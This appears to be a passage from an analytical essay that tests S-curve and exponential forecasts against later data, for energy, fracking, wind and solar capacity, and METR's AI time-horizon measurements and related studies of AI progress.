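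The refit forecast that renewables other than hydroelectricity would reach a 5.4% share in 2050, but according to BP their share was already 5.7% in 2020. The model's starting value was also too low, at 1.1% for 2018 compared with BP's figure of 3.6% for 2017. In another version of the analysis, Modis (2024) uses the same method but forecasts that coal and oil together, natural gas, and renewables will each supply around 30% by the middle of the century. For renewables, that is more than five times the refit's forecast.

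His forecast of total energy use also missed in its first year. A logistic fit to data from 1860 to 2017 put the midpoint in 1997 and gave 13,386 million tonnes of oil equivalent for 2018, with a 90% range extending 1.9% above that. BP later reported 13,865 million tonnes, 3.6% above the forecast. The fitted curve was already below actual consumption when the forecast began, so the range didn't reflect the latest data.

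American fracking is another test of a fit made before the peak. Modis used monthly production data up to April 2018 and estimated that 30% of the eventual total had been produced by then. The fit put the peak in February 2021, give or take a year and a half, and implied that fracked wells would produce 2.0 billion barrels in 2025. Including conventional wells, the country would produce 2.9 billion.

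It actually produced about 5.0 billion barrels that year. Even if conventional output had stayed at the 1.7 billion barrels his model gave for 2018, fracking would have supplied 3.3 billion, over 60% more than forecast. The stated uncertainty in the ceiling, 30% at 95% confidence, covered noise around a logistic curve but not the possibility that drilling would continue on a different path.

### Wind and solar power

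Wind and solar power have repeatedly outgrown forecasts that they would level off. In 2017 Jan Petter Hansen and colleagues used logistic fits to argue that combined wind and solar capacity would level off at about 1.8 terawatts by 2030. Installed capacity passed that level in 2022. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted about 3.0 terawatts at the end of 2024, including more than 0.5 terawatts added that year.

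The world had about 0.9 terawatts of wind and solar capacity at the end of 2017, so the forecast ceiling was twice the total at the time of publication. Sandberg and colleagues found that early logistic fits tend towards a ceiling of twice the current value. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so the forecast implied that yearly additions would peak at about that time. Instead, they more than tripled by 2024.

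Official forecasters made a similar mistake without fitting S-curves. Astral Codex Ten shows a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares solar projections from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* with actual installations. The editions repeatedly projected that yearly installations would stay roughly level or fall, but they kept growing. The agency's scenarios were based on stated policies, so they were not pure predictions, but anyone who used them as forecasts would have underestimated installations each time.

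### Slopes already reached

Aleh Cherp and colleagues applied S-curves to wind and solar power more cautiously in 2021. They fitted growth curves to individual countries and picked out those where growth had already stopped accelerating. They then divided the maximum slope of each selected country's curve by its total electricity supply to compare large and small countries.

The typical maximum slope was 0.8% of electricity supply a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar. The middle half of countries ranged from 0.6% to 1.1% for wind and from 0.4% to 0.9% for solar. Cherp and colleagues compared these slopes with scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5 °C. Half of the scenarios required the whole world to add more than 1.3% of electricity supply a year from wind, and half required more than 1.4% from solar. Countries that started later had not reached higher maximum slopes, so there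 was little sign that the world as a whole would easily exceed the leaders.

A slope that a country has already reached is safer evidence than a projected ceiling because the slope is largely observed. The ceiling depends on how growth slows after the last data point. If a country's additions peak at 100 units a year when its total is 500, a logistic curve puts the ceiling at 1,000 and a Gompertz curve at 1,359. Later data may change the estimated ceiling, but the country will still have added 100 units in a year.

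This advantage exists only after growth has stopped accelerating. Before that, the maximum slope is still to come, and on a logistic curve it equals rK/4, so it is as uncertain as the ceiling K. Cherp and colleagues therefore had to separate countries with stable growth from those where growth was still accelerating.

For a technology with almost no record of its own, forecasters can use the slopes of other technologies. Tsimafei Kazlou, Cherp and Jessica Jewell did this in 2024 for carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and stores it underground. They found that keeping warming to 2 °C would require the technology to accelerate at least as fast in the 2030s as wind power did in the 2000s, and to grow faster after 2040 than nuclear power did in the 1970s and 1980s. Only 10% of the climate scenarios they examined stayed within what they considered feasible. The result depends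 on whether wind and nuclear power are good comparisons for a technology that mostly disposes of waste.

A past maximum also doesn't rule out a higher rate. According to the research group Ember, the world's solar output rose by 474 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of all electricity. This global rate was more than twice the typical national maximum that Cherp and colleagues had found three years earlier, and slightly faster than required in half of their 1.5 °C scenarios.

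## Fits to trends in AI capability

AI capability has no natural unit such as barrels or cases, so an analyst has to choose a measure before fitting a curve. Many benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. That score must flatten as it approaches 100%, even if the model's underlying ability keeps improving. An analyst who wants to know whether ability itself is levelling off needs a measure with no upper limit. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in March 2025.

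### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. Models usually finish much faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Horizons in other fields can be very different. Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of the measure, writes in a note on its limits for METR (2026) that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

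METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-β(ln h - ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

This logistic curve is a function of task length, not time, and its ceiling is 100% by definition, so it has no bearing on whether progress will level off. To track progress over time, METR plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date. In the original study, the logarithms of the horizons lay close to a straight line, with the horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. The dispute is over whether a logistic curve fits this second plot better.

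Benchmark scores are poor evidence of a slowdown because of the first curve. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months forever and β is 1, so the odds of success are the horizon divided by the task length, h/t. On one-hour tasks, the success rate is 11% a year before the horizon reaches one hour, 50% when it does, 89% a year later and 98% a year after that. The score follows an exact logistic curve even though the horizon keeps growing eightfold every year.

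### A midpoint in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the horizons themselves, using the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted midpoint was 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth in the horizon had already peaked. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These figures are evidently in squared minutes, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

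Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison between the S-curve and METR's curve isn't fair. They judged both curves by squared error in the raw horizons, which they had fitted the S-curve to minimise, whereas METR had minimised squared error in the logarithms. The S-curve also had three adjustable parameters instead of two. Their table of errors doesn't include a simple exponential fitted to the raw horizons, which would have been the natural comparison.

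Fitting on the raw scale also gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. A 10% miss counts more than a thousand times as much for GPT-5, with a horizon of 137 minutes, as for GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes. The five models from before 2024 barely affect the fit as long as the curve stays near zero in that period.

Progress was relatively slow between two of the later models, o3 and GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out 16 weeks later. That is a doubling every six and a half months, in line with the trend since 2019 but slower than the roughly four months that other analysts found for recent models. If a fitted curve depends mainly on the latest points, such a lull can look like an approaching ceiling.

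METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to progress. It has seen no evidence that growth in horizons is slowing, and when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. The second reason is sound, as the three-reading example showed, but it implies only that a logistic fit is uninformative. METR also calls the fit poor, although a logistic curve with a distant ceiling matches exponential data about as well as an exponential does.

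### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for progress to level off. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, learn in training to work through a problem step by step before answering. The equation is

h = c1 × b(d) × (1 + c2 × g(d))

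where d is the release date, b is the base model's ability, g is the quality of its reasoning, and c1 and c2 are constants. Both b and g follow logistic curves, and g is zero for models that don't reason. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because its proportional growth rate is the sum of its factors' rates. If four factors each start growing at rate r, their product starts growing at 4r. Its growth rate falls by roughly r each time a factor passes its midpoint, and it stops growing only after the last factor has done so. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for evenly spaced midpoints. Under their model, exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs replace those running out, and they leave it to others to judge whether that will happen.

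The idea is plausible, but the estimated dates are unreliable. The single curve and the two-part model put the last midpoint exactly a year apart, although both were fitted to test results from the same 15 AI models. Ge and colleagues had too few AI models to test the curves on data left out of the fit, and they state that their goal "is not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". They wanted to show that a plateau was as defensible as continued exponential growth.

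### What the next models did

The single curve still implies a ceiling that later measurements can test. On 6 June 2025 the record horizon was between o3's 92 minutes and the 110 minutes of Grok 4, which came out in July. The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes at its midpoint, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes. (Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, so this is an estimate.)

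| Model | METR published the horizon | 50% horizon | Share of the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 46% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | 55% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 145% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | about 360% |

The preprint is dated 9 February 2026, seven weeks after METR published its horizon estimate for Opus 4.5, but the fit did not include that model. The estimate's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, too wide to rule out the ceiling by itself. Kwa had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, though either would exceed the ceiling.

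Opus 4.6 is much stronger evidence. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end is well above 3 hours 20 minutes.

METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, between the two measurements, so the figure for Opus 4.6 isn't strictly comparable with the fitted data. But the doubling time stayed at 196 days when METR (2026) joined the new estimates to the old ones for early models. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Another cut of that size would still leave the lower end of the estimate for Opus 4.6 above four hours.

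In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A ceiling of 3 hours 20 minutes still fails, because it is far inside the reliable range. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR often had only estimates of how long people would need for them. Once models solve most of these tasks, it is no longer possible to tell from the data whether growth is still exponential or has slowed.

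For the same reason, this series was never a proper test of the two-part model. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and levelled off only after that, but METR added nothing to the original plot after the Mythos figure from May.

Forecasts that extrapolated the exponential were also too low. METR's long-run trend implied a record of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra forecast a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

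Ge and colleagues later turned their argument into a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They changed the title from a question to a statement, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still puts the midpoint in the past and still disclaims any rigorous forecast, which is hard to reconcile with the firmer title. It now also calls for better methods of evaluating AI forecasts. A good first step would have been to score the fitted curve against the models released since.

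### Four shapes that fit equally well

One wrong forecast of a ceiling doesn't prove that growth is exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalysed the task results with a Bayesian version of item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so two tasks of the same length can differ in how hard they are for AI.

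Moss then tried four shapes for the trend in ability over time. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic bends upwards, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating shape is an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted almost equally well, but their forecasts were very different. The table gives the average forecast date and 95% interval for each shape.

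| Shape | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

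A METR researcher replied that Moss had left out the early models and some of the shapes would probably fit the record since 2019 poorly. Moss refitted all four shapes to the full record, and their scores were again too close to choose between them. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs about the shape.

Other assumptions can affect a forecast as much as a ceiling does. Kwa points to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project with a parameter for how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing that parameter moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

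Moss also treated the human times as exact, which makes all the intervals too narrow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed far more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if people's times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another. An error that affected all tasks equally would scale the fitted ceiling and the later horizons together, so it wouldn't reconcile the S-curve with those horizons. But METR may have assigned its strongest professionals to the hardest tasks, which could bias the trend.

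Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to a real forecasting test. It fitted eight curves to the early part of four measures of capability and scored them on later models, then added one model to the fitted data and repeated the process. On three measures, including METR's horizon, two straight lines described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line was best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

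This supports Ge and colleagues on one point, since reasoning looks like a separate technology with its own trend. But none of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the test couldn't show whether that trend was starting to level off. The three measures that accelerated also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

### An uneven ruler

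A time horizon is a statistical estimate, and equal increases in it do not necessarily correspond to equal increases in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this in October with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, whereas Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curved relationship.

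The curve relating how long tasks take people to how difficult they are for AI was nearly flat for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people 20 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 3. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Estimates based on this curve predicted the results of held-out tasks better than METR's method did, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

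An uneven scale can bend a growth curve even when ability rises steadily. The time horizon rises quickly where the curve of difficulty against task length is flat, and more slowly where it is steep. An analyst who fitted an S-curve across both stretches could mistake the slowdown for a ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian, whose task suite stops at 30 hours, warn that longer tasks may bring new flat or steep stretches, and nobody can know where until those tasks exist.

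They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted ability directly instead of converting it into hours, the rescaled values almost coincided with METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. So the trend in METR's plot may describe ability better than it describes hours of human work.

### Newer measurements

METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. Models designed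 evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is evidence against a general plateau in mid-2026, at least for tasks with checkable answers. It doesn't show how far the trend extends to other work, where there is much less data to fit.

AI companies also record pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models since GPT-3.5, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. It then fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast, which no curve fitted to the earlier data would have predicted.

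Any extrapolation depends on what caused the break. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the slope should fall back once the company has caught up, and the acceleration is one more wave with its own peak. There are too few models since February to distinguish this from a lasting change.

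Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The next day, METR researchers noted that two broader capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss (reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss has a floor, because no model can predict text better than the text's inherent randomness allows. Like a score out of 100%, it must eventually level off even if ability keeps improving.

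There is some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up.

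The blogger nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) suggests that recent speedups in AI progress may be separate steps rather than the start of a compounding acceleration. On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice, and both speedups may have come from large-scale training in reasoning, which reached Anthropic later.

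### Who has to explain the trend

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts the fit by Ge and colleagues first in a list of slowdowns that people forecast too early. He accepts that every exponential ends. The air speed record rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. But an engineer could have explained that limit from the physics of ramjets, and an economist could have explained why nobody paid for anything faster.

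Alexander therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI will plateau before it reaches a worrying level. He thinks they should either show where existing models of AI's drivers, such as data centres and better algorithms, are wrong, or by default expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, this default gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

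The best reply is that people who extrapolate the exponential must also justify their forecast. As Ge and colleagues argue, it assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time, and Moss's four curves show that the data alone don't justify that assumption. Forecasters also know something about AI. By Alexander's own account, those who study the inputs think that developers can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, which may be less than the default of seven. They also think that AI's help with research might speed up progress after that, so their knowledge widens the range in both directions.

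It is still fair to make Alexander's demand of anyone who predicts a date or a level. Ge and colleagues did describe a process, the maturing of reasoning methods, and it may slow progress. But they took the date when those methods would mature, and the length of the tasks that models could handle by then, from the fitted curve rather than from that process.
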